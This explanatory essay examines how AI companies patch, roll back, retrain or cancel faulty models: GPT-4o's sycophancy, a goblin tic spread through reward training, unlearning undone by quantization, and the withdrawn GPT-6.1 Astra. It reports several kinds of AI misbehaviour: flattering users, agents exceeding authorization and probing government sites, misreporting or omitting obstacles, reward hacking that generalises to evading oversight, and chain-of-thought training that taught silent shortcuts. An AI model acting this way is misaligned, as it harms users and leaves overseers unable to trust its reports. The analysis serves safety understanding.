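The people who noticed a problem did so by talking to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for this check, reported that HH felt off, too eager to keep the conversation going and too lavish with its praise. According to OpenAI, sycophancy did not come up explicitly in this testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, though OpenAI's may understate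 how specific the warning was.

OpenAI relied on the numbers rather than its testers' unease, and later said that this was "the wrong call". The mistake is understandable, because a company that blocked every update that made a tester uneasy would release very little. But OpenAI could have tested whether the unease was justified by writing a few hundred prompts describing bad plans, running the old and new versions on them, and counting how often each one praised the plan. That would probably have taken a few days at most.

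### The patch on Sunday night

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentioned only "subtle changes to the way it responds". Users complained right away, and staff spent two days watching the feedback and other early signals. On Sunday the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", as quoted in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*.

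Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog post, compares the old and new wording, which another user had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt included "Try to match the user's vibe". The new one included instructions to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

OpenAI later confirmed that the sentence about vibes in the old system prompt had not caused the problem, and other observers reported that it had been there for much longer. One OpenAI employee had at first given roughly the impression that the sentence was the cause and that deleting it was the cure, writing that the original system message had had unintended effects and that the company had "found an antidote". The new wording was a patch that told the model to hold back, while HH's weights still inclined it to flatter.

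A patch like this is quick but weak. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for a later model, acknowledges that system prompts affect a model's answers less than changes in post-training do. Post-training on many examples had shifted GPT-4o's weights towards flattering answers, and a sentence in the prompt has to counteract that shift in every conversation, alongside whatever the user writes. Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix, and one said that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train their models.

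### Why the rollback took a day

OpenAI started the full rollback on Monday. On Tuesday, Altman reported that free users had gone back to the old version overnight and that paying users would follow later that day (The Decoder, 2025). The update, HH, had been reaching users for about five days. OpenAI spent only one of those days on the rollback and most of the others noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

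CrowdStrike had withdrawn its bad file 78 minutes after releasing it. OpenAI said its rollback took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. It did not elaborate, but the reason is plausible given how companies generally run large models. Unlike a system prompt, the weights of a large model can fill the memory of several specialised chips, and a popular service runs many copies at once. To switch one copy, engineers stop sending it new requests, let it finish the answers it is writing, load the old weights and check that it works. Meanwhile, the other copies have to handle its traffic.

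A company that switches 5% of its machines at a time and spends an hour on each batch needs 20 hours to switch them all. Most of each hour may be spent watching for errors rather than loading files. OpenAI could presumably have gone faster by switching more machines at once, at a greater risk of an outage. With the patch already in place, a few more hours of flattery were probably better than breaking ChatGPT for hundreds of millions of people. If the fault were more dangerous, an outage might be better.

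OpenAI could roll back the update because it had kept the earlier weights. It also controlled the service through which everyone used the model, so customers did not have to repair anything, unlike the companies that had to delete CrowdStrike's file machine by machine.

The update was only a few days old, which made it easier to roll back. When HH was released, Neowin (2025) reported that it was available in ChatGPT but not yet through the API, which other companies' software uses to call a model. Outside businesses had therefore not built anything on it. Users had also had little time to get attached to it, as some later did to GPT-4o itself.

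### The version that came back

After the rollback, a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It replied that there was no evidence that any human was literally a deity. The reply was reassuring, but it was the answer to a single, fairly easy question.

OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. It was one of the "last couple of" updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better than earlier versions at maths, science and coding. The previous GPT-4o update in the release notes was from January 29. Combining GG's coding ability with the January personality would have taken more training.

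OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt for the earlier version it restored, according to the GPT-5 system card. The rollback removed whatever flattery the update had added, and the prompt change countered some of the flattery the earlier version already had. Users lost the update's improvements in science and maths and in how the model chose what to remember about them, but the loss was small because they had had the update for less than a week.

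A rollback could not undo the conversations people had already had. If ChatGPT encouraged somebody on Saturday to quit a job or stop speaking to a relative, restoring the old weights on Tuesday did not change that person's mind. ChatGPT's memory may also have been a problem. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not say in either account whether it had checked what ChatGPT saved about users while HH was running.

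The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Its reporters do not attribute these cases to HH, which was in use for only a few days, and a list of cases can't show how many ChatGPT caused. But they describe ChatGPT as an echo chamber for some people throughout that spring and summer, and GG was the default for most of that period, so the rollback did little to fix the problem for those people.

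### Whether later models flatter less

OpenAI attempted a proper fix by training a new model, GPT-5, which it released on August 7, 2025, 100 days after Altman announced the last stage of the rollback. During post-training, OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These figures may somewhat overstate the improvement, because a model trained on a sycophancy score tends to do well on similar scores.

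*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an outside audit, found an improvement of about the same size. Another model played a user with conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudo-scientific ideas. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand for 20 turns per conversation and graded each reply. GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5, counting sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and reinforcement of delusions. But GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

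The same audit gives a rough idea of how the model behaves without the patch. Its researchers also tested GPT-4o through the API, outside the ChatGPT app, and found nearly twice as much bad behaviour as in the app. They assumed from OpenAI's documentation that the underlying model was the same. If so, the system prompt or something else in the app was suppressing much of the bad behaviour. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the model behaved worse in the app than through the API. When the researchers tested the same API model two months apart, its behaviour reversed completely, which makes it hard for an outsider to confirm that a company has fixed anything.

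Other measurements are less encouraging. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including several from 2026. Every model gave more arguments for what the user was leaning towards than against it, and there was no significant trend after 2024. This is consistent with OpenAI's figures, because a model can stop calling users geniuses and still give them mostly the arguments they would like to hear.

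Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested how long a model sticks to a correct answer when a simulated user insists on a false one. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model from 2026, failed on 25% of the questions by the fifth turn and 65% by the twenty-fifth. It was still the most resistant of the four commercial models in the study. Few real users would argue a point for 25 turns, so the 65% figure overstates the everyday problem. But a company that tested only five turns would miss more than half of the failures found over 25.

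### What OpenAI changed before later releases

OpenAI promised in May 2025 that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence was a tester's impression. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to publish fuller release notes, and in some cases to run an early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback. It kept at least the promise about testing. The GPT-5 system card includes sycophancy scores, and when OpenAI updated that model in October 2025, it added tests for emotional reliance.

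OpenAI has also continued to use rollbacks. In June 2025, it withdrew a new version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after its release because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. Such monitoring would probably not have caught HH, since praising a bad business plan does not usually break a content rule.

Some faults of style still reach users, and OpenAI does not always respond by rolling back the model. In March 2026, less than two weeks after introducing GPT-5.3 Instant, it released an update that cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…" at the end of answers. This corrected the model without removing its other improvements, which OpenAI had been unable to do quickly with HH.

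The commercial pressure has also continued. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. HH had beaten the other candidates on daily return visits, among other measures.

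## The goblin habit that passed from one OpenAI model to the next

Between November 2025 and April 2026, successive OpenAI models mentioned goblins more and more often in unrelated answers. They also mentioned gremlins, trolls and raccoons, mostly in metaphors. This did no real harm, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a single "little goblin" as potentially charming. But the habit was surprisingly hard to remove, and a rollback would not have helped much. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update when it was only a few days old, but the goblins had built up over about five months and several models. Returning to a version from before they appeared would have undone OpenAI's other improvements since then.

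### How OpenAI found the cause

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. A word can increase that much and still be rare, for example by going from 4 answers in 100,000 to 11. OpenAI did not find the increase especially alarming at the time.

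GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, mentioned goblins far more. Android Authority's *OpenAI explains why ChatGPT was obsessed with goblins for a while* puts the increase since GPT-5.2 at nearly 40-fold, and some users complained that the word turned up in almost every conversation. OpenAI investigated again and found that most of the mentions came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is nearly 80 times the rate of all the other settings together.

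The system prompt for Nerdy told ChatGPT to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which partly explains the goblin habit. But the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training as well. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers a model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to teach the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures.

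Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks call for more goblins. It does not show whether the reward favoured the word itself or a playful style that often came with it, but training made both more likely in either case.

People outside OpenAI had little chance of working this out. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post from just before OpenAI's explanation, collects their guesses, including that the people who rate answers liked goblins and that the model had picked up programmers' slang for mysterious bugs. The post also describes about an hour of attempts to reproduce the habit, which mostly failed. GPT-5.5 chose the giraffe all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G. The post treats this as evidence against reward training as the cause, which was a reasonable inference but turned out to be wrong. Even OpenAI, which had the practice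 answers, the reward scores and the traffic from each personality, took until the spring to find the cause.

### How a rewarded style carried a word with it

OpenAI describes the spread as a loop. Filled out a little, it works like this:

1. OpenAI rewards a playful style, but only in answers that the model writes under the Nerdy prompt.
2. Some of the answers that earn a high reward happen to contain a goblin.
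3. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like those, so its next practice answers contain more goblins.
4. OpenAI uses some of the model's answers as worked examples in supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns to imitate examples.
5. The model that learns from these examples uses the word even more readily, and its own answers may become examples in turn.

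A weak preference is enough to start this, because it compounds. Suppose that one answer in 100 mentions a goblin, and that each round of training multiplies the odds of a mention by 1.2. After $n$ rounds the odds are

$o_n = 1.2^{\,n} \, o_0$

where $o_0$ is the starting odds, 1 to 99. After one round, 1.2% of answers mention a goblin, which hardly anyone would notice. After ten rounds it is about 6%, and after twenty about 28%. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone who compared each version only with the one before it could miss the trend.

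OpenAI gave the reward only in the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread beyond it because a personality is just a different system prompt, and the same weights write the answers with and without it. Training that adjusts the weights to produce more goblins under one prompt can also produce more of them under others. OpenAI tested this by counting creature words during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it, although the Nerdy answers started from a much higher level.

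The worked examples then carried the habit from one model to another. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons that were out of place. Most mentions of frogs were relevant.

A fault that a language model inherits this way differs from a bug in an ordinary program. Programmers who copy a faulty function into a new program can at least search for the same lines of code. GPT-5.5 could pick up the habit from text that somebody had chosen for its good answers and that happened to mention goblins. OpenAI could find those examples easily once it knew which words to look for, but there is no similar keyword for finding examples that teach a model to agree with the user or skip a safety check.

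### What OpenAI removed and what it covered

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, went down. This removed the prompt that brought out the habit most strongly but left the weights unchanged. It also took away an option that some users had presumably enjoyed. The other personalities had produced a third of the mentions, so retiring Nerdy could not have removed much more than two thirds of them.

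OpenAI also filtered creature words out of its training data and removed the reward that favoured creatures. These changes addressed the source of the fault, but they could help only models that OpenAI had not yet trained, and it had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

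Employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt there. The instruction, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), listed six creatures and barred the model from mentioning them, or any others, unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, it appeared twice in the prompt. The public learned of the habit by reading the prompt in the code that OpenAI publishes for the Codex command-line program.

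This was a patch, like the change to GPT-4o's system prompt a year earlier, and the habit was still in the weights. OpenAI more or less acknowledged this by publishing a short command that starts Codex without the goblin instruction, for anyone who wanted to "let the creatures run free". LM Arena, a website where people compare different models' answers, didn't use the instruction either. It posted a chart of creature words in GPT models' answers on the site as confirmation that the habit was real.

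Instructions can also have unintended effects. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports a test in which GPT-5.5 had to say in one word whether goblins were good or bad. It answered "bad" all ten times without a system prompt and "good" all ten times with the Codex prompt, which banned goblins. That prompt contains a great deal besides the ban, so the ban may not have caused the change. A prompt could just as easily change the model's answer to a more important question.

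The patch was clearly the right choice for a fault this harmless. How well the changes at the source worked is less certain. If they worked, the models OpenAI trained after GPT-5.5 should mention goblins less often even without an instruction to suppress them. But Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed the evidence up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of such habits in the newest models. They also warn that a list of banned words can change the surface of a model's writing without changing its judgments. This limitation would matter for a fault like flattery, though it hardly matters for goblins.

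### What the computing costs

OpenAI could have retrained GPT-5.5 instead of patching it. The cost would have depended mostly on how early in the training process it had to restart.

A common rule of thumb gives the amount of computation needed to train a model:

$C \approx 6ND$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, usually called parameters, $D$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, and $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how each weight should change takes about four more.

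DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, is a convenient example because its makers published the figures. It has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so $N$ is 37 billion. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives

$C \approx 6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$

operations. The more detailed formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) give 2.9 × 10²⁴, which is close enough for a rule of thumb.

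According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.664 million hours of chip time. Dividing the number of operations by that time suggests that each chip did about 340 trillion useful operations a second. DeepSeek had 2,048 of these chips, so pretraining took a little under two months. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, pretraining cost about $5.3 million.

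DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 5,000 chip hours, which comes to $10,000, or roughly one five-hundredth as much. The same machines could have done it in a few hours. On these figures, repeating it to remove a bad habit would have added very little to the model's cost.

That would be far too optimistic today. DeepSeek counted only the final training run, not the research and experiments before it. Its new model also got much of its reasoning ability from DeepSeek's R1 series, whose training was also left out of the cost. Companies have since begun to rely much more on reinforcement learning, too. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists published costs for several models, including about $530,000 for MiniMax-M1's three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips.

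The Chinese company Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning alone for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). That is 260 times what DeepSeek reported for all of post-training. Xiaomi's model uses 42 billion weights per token and was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, so by the rule its pretraining needed about 2.3 times as much computation as DeepSeek-V3's. If Xiaomi's chips were as efficient as DeepSeek's and cost the same, pretraining would have cost roughly $12 million, and reinforcement learning about a fifth as much.

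The rule does not work for reinforcement learning, because much of the money goes on things other than adjusting the weights. Xiaomi spent 43.8% of the $2.6 million on having the model write practice answers, 12.7% on grading them, and 43.5% on the training itself. A company repeating this stage with a corrected reward would have to pay for the answers and the grading again, since a new reward leads to different answers.

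OpenAI does not publish the size of the models behind ChatGPT, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for GPT-5.5. By the same rule, though, a model with ten times as many active weights as DeepSeek-V3, trained on ten times as much text, would need 100 times the computation. At DeepSeek's prices, its pretraining would cost about $530 million.

OpenAI was fairly lucky that the goblin habit came from post-training, because it would have had to repeat only that stage to remove the habit at the source. If the fault had come from the pretraining text, OpenAI would have had to pay for all of the training again.

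### The rest of the delay

Computing is often not the slowest part of correcting a model. OpenAI first measured the goblin habit in November and found the cause only after GPT-5.4 had come out in March, though for most of that time it was not looking very hard. Retraining before then would have been pointless, because the same reward and examples would have produced the same habit.

Even when engineers know what to change, they rarely get it right in one run. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, puts the post-training of its 32-billion-parameter model at about nine days. The team ran each stage several times with different settings because the theory of post-training, particularly of reinforcement learning, is not good enough to predict which settings will work. One set of runs needed about 18 hours of computing but took several days because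 the machines kept failing. Testing the intermediate versions also took a larger share of the computing than it had in pretraining, since reasoning models write long answers to every test question. Nine days is still short compared with the whole training of a later version, which took about 1.4 million chip hours according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, equivalent to 56 days on its 1,024 chips.

A retrained model also needs to go through safety tests again, including tests for faults the old model never had. Pearl (2026) reported in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy but worse on deception and on asking for permission. The usual tests may not be enough. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates on consequential tasks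 were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and they more often agreed with false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so a company that ran only those benchmarks after retraining a model to sound friendlier would have missed these problems.

Repairing a model also takes time away from building the next one, because both need the same chips and often the same people. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 less than two months apart. If it had spent two months retraining and retesting GPT-5.4 to remove the goblin habit, the repaired version would have come out after GPT-5.5. It makes sense to wait and fix a small fault in the next model, but this works only if somebody finds the cause before that model's training begins.

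Some repairs are much faster. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on September 22, 2026, and the model often made identical tool calls more than once in a single response. On September 25, Xiaomi replaced it with a version that did this less often. It probably helped that a program can count identical calls automatically, though a program can also count mentions of goblins once somebody thinks to look for them. Wu and colleagues point out that the new version kept the old name, so a business that called the model on September 24 and again on September 26 got two different models without having changed anything. Most customers were probably glad of the replacement, but anyone who had carefully tested the first version would have had to start again.

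### Taking something out of finished weights

Companies could avoid this waiting if they could remove one thing from a finished model. Researchers call the attempt machine unlearning, which *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) defines as removing particular knowledge from a model without making the model much worse overall. Privacy law is one reason to want it. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) mentions the European Union's data protection regulation, under which a person can ask a company to erase their data. If a reliable method had existed, the FTC could have told Everalbum to remove its users' faces from its models and keep the rest.

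A simple version uses two sets of examples. The forget set holds what the model should lose, and the retain set holds a sample of what it should keep. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the model's errors. Unlearning does that for the retain set and the opposite for the forget set:

$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \, g(w_t, f_t) - \eta \, g(w_t, r_t)$

As before, $w_t$ is the weights, $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the gradient. $f_t$ is a batch from the forget set, and $r_t$ is a batch from the retain set. Adding the gradient on $f_t$ makes the model worse at the forget set, while subtracting the gradient on $r_t$ keeps it good at the rest.

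This takes little compute because both sets are tiny compared with the original training data. It starts from the finished weights and adjusts them until the model does badly enough on questions about the forgotten material, which does not reverse the original training. Ideally, the model would then behave as if it had never seen the forget set, but only retraining without that set guarantees this. A model may also fail the questions while most of what it learned is still in the weights.

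Compression turned out to be a simple way to check whether unlearning had worked. Researchers usually test unlearning on weights stored with 16 binary digits each, but companies often store them with 4 to save memory, and Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.6 specifically for 4-digit storage. Four binary digits allow only 16 values, so compression rounds each weight to the nearest one. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart. A weight of 0.52 becomes 0.5. If unlearning has moved that weight to 0.53, it still becomes 0.5, so rounding erases the change.

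Unlearning usually changes each weight only slightly, to avoid damaging the rest of the model, so rounding the weights can erase the changes. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that with standard methods, more than 99.9% of the weights had the same value after 4-bit rounding as they would have had without unlearning. In some settings, rounding brought back more than 80% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. This can happen without an attack, simply because a company rounds the weights to save money on memory.

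Khan and Sohel tested seven unlearning methods on a small Llama model with 8 billion weights. Compressing the models by rounding their weights to 8 bits did no harm, but rounding to 4 bits restored forgotten content, even in models that had passed an audit before compression. No single method made the model forget thoroughly, kept it useful and withstood the rounding. Khan and Sohel propose a method that allows for the rounding during unlearning, and recommend that everyone routinely test compressed models. That seems right, since the compressed model is the one people will use.

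Some newer methods hold up better. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), researchers made a model forget a collection of books and then compressed it to 4 bits. Its scores for knowledge of the books did not rise, and one of them fell. With news articles, the score for reciting the text word for word rose from 1.1 to 5.8, which is still low, but the score for answering questions about the articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8. The method described in *KUDA* (2026) showed no evident recovery of removed knowledge after compression. It also withstood prompts designed to draw that knowledge out. When the same prompts were used against an older method, the model showed more knowledge of the forgotten subject than one retrained without it.

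Both results come from the people who invented the methods, and new tests tend to find what older ones missed. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle pictures as well as text, describes three such tests: compressing the model, briefly training it again to see whether the knowledge comes back, and examining its internal activity for traces that never reach the answers. The paper counts an improvement after compression as recovery only if the model's answers to comparable control questions changed less. This is a sensible precaution, because rounding can shift all sorts of answers. The paper treats the return of knowledge as a sign that an earlier verdict of successful unlearning may have been too generous.

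Unlearning would have been a poor way to fix the goblin habit. Unlearning methods are mostly designed to remove knowledge from a model, but OpenAI wanted GPT-5.5 to know what a goblin is and rarely bring one up. A forget set made of every answer containing the word would have included good answers about folklore and fantasy novels, and training the model to do badly on those would have created a worse fault than the original one.

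## GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled before release

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it did worse than its predecessor on two kinds of safety test. No customer had built anything on the new model, so OpenAI had nothing to roll back. GPT-6 Astra, which had come out on September 3, stayed in service. If OpenAI had listened to its uneasy testers in April 2025, it might have cancelled the flattering GPT-4o update before release too.

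The Wall Street Journal first reported the cancellation on Monday, September 28, and OpenAI confirmed it to Reuters, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI had built the model to handle harder tasks with less human help, and planned to use it in ChatGPT and Codex. The company's other releases went ahead, including GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper related model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a "breakneck" pace, with two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, arriving the week before the cancellation.

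### Less lazy, but less careful

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "laziness", which roughly means giving up too early or doing less than the user asked. But she said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization or for how it described its work to the user. According to the Journal's report, which Pearl quotes, the model would go ahead with a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. It also was not always honest about what it had and had not done.

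GPT-6.1 Astra's two faults make each other worse. Suppose a user asks an agent to update 40 customer records, and three of them are locked. A good agent would update the other 37 and report that it could not open those three. An agent with both faults might find a colleague's password in a shared folder, use it to unlock the three records, and report only that all 40 are up to date. If the agent had mentioned the password, the user could have changed it and checked the records, but this report gives the user no reason to do either.

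Jain told the Journal that there is a trade-off, and that OpenAI has to find "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness". In the example, if training rewards an agent only for the share of records it updates, the honest agent scores 37 out of 40 and the one that borrowed a password scores 40 out of 40. Rewarding persistence therefore also rewards overreach, unless the grading also checks whether the agent had permission and whether its report was true. Both are much harder to grade than the number of records updated. If the penalty for overreach is too heavy, the agent may start asking permission for every step, and users will call it lazy again.

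This may not be exactly what happened inside OpenAI, but it would explain why one round of training reduced the first fault and made the other two worse.

### How new training can undo an old repair

OpenAI appeared to have dealt with overreach only a few weeks earlier. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was allowed to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when OpenAI ran it without its product safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. By the end of the same month, the next version had lost some of this progress, though Jain's "didn't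 quite" suggests that it had not lost all of it.

In software, a regression is an old fault that returns or a new one that a change introduces. To catch regressions, programmers usually write a test for every bug they fix and run all the tests before each release. OpenAI does something similar with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. It checks new models against the jailbreaks that testers found in earlier ones.

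Regression tests are less reassuring for a language model than for a billing program. A programmer can often work out which parts of a program a change could affect, but a company that trains a model to be less lazy can't rule out an effect on its honesty or arithmetic without testing for one.

In one experiment, narrow training changed a model's behavior beyond what the training examples contained. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training GPT-4.1 on examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing it properly. The examples involved only minor harm, but after training, the model's rate of successful reward hacking on tasks where hacking caused serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. In another version, the training tasks had no oversight, but the rate of hacks that required evading oversight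 rose from 23% to 50%. A reviewer reading the training examples would have found no serious harm or evasion of oversight in them.

The researchers taught the bad habit on purpose, and all their tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so a company's ordinary training would probably spread a habit less. But the effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, so it may be larger still in the much bigger models that some companies train.

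### The pause in tool-use training

Cancelling a release protects the people who would have used the model, but not those it can affect during training and testing, when it may already have internet access.

On Friday, September 25, three days before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI said it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company paused training of its latest models within hours. In one incident, agents found developer keys for the Department of Education's data, though they collected only public information. In another, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to.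 Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website, but OpenAI has not confirmed that.

Stanciuc describes the pause more narrowly, as a suspension of the training that lets OpenAI's most capable models use tools. That would be a sensible response, because a model without tools can't visit a government website. It would also have let OpenAI continue other kinds of training.

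This was OpenAI's second pause in three months, after one in July over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. It did not name the safeguards in its statement, so an outsider could not have judged whether it had met that condition.

The pause and the cancellation were separate decisions, although they came within three days of each other and both concerned agents that exceeded their instructions. The website incidents happened in the summer, while Jain's reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra were the model's own test results. The measures also differ in effect, since a pause prevents further incidents in training but does not change any finished model.

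### What changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI did not announce a repaired GPT-6.1 Astra. It said it would work on making its next models safer, and on November 17, 50 days after the cancellation became public, it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The wait caused customers little trouble, since they had GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, puts the new Astra's price at 80% of GPT-6 Astra's.

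OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other tests of alignment (whether a model does what its makers and users intend), particularly those involving long tasks with tools.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports, under the heading "Blocker Deception", that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. This resembles one of the reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, although leaving out an obstacle is not quite the same as giving a false account of an action. GPT-6 Astra is the right comparison for customers deciding whether to switch, but it does not show whether the new models report their work more truthfully than the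 cancelled one did.

OpenAI added instructions in Codex that it says substantially reduce the omissions. This is a patch, like the ban on goblins. A business that calls GPT-6.2 Astra through the API with its own prompt would presumably have to write and test a similar instruction. This would be well worth doing for a support agent or a coding tool, because users usually stop checking a job once they read that it is finished.

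The new training also made the models easier to jailbreak. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed commentary on the system card, says the change partly mitigated the problem and credits OpenAI for reporting it plainly.

### A correction that taught a model to keep quiet

A retrained model can also look repaired when it has only stopped showing the fault. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) gives a clear example involving chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, because it often shows when a model is planning to cheat.

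In one of Google's training runs, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. The run was small, and Google did not use it in any production model, including Gemini 4 Argon. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

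Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a fixed set of tasks at the start, 112 of them silently. If the total rose by 26%, in line with the signs of shortcuts in its solutions, it took 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while the ones it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. An engineer who counted telltale words would have thought the correction was working very well.

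The cause is not mysterious. Suppose a shortcut earns a model an extra $s$ points, the penalty is $c$ points, and the grader notices the shortcut with probability $q$. On average the shortcut gains

$s - qc$

points. With $s = 0.3$ and $c = 1$, a shortcut that the model discusses openly, and that the grader notices 80% of the time, loses half a point. If the grader notices silent shortcuts only 10% of the time, a silent one gains 0.2. Training then favours silence over honest work, which gains nothing extra. The numbers are invented, but the same thing can happen whenever a grader is much better at catching a model that mentions its shortcuts.

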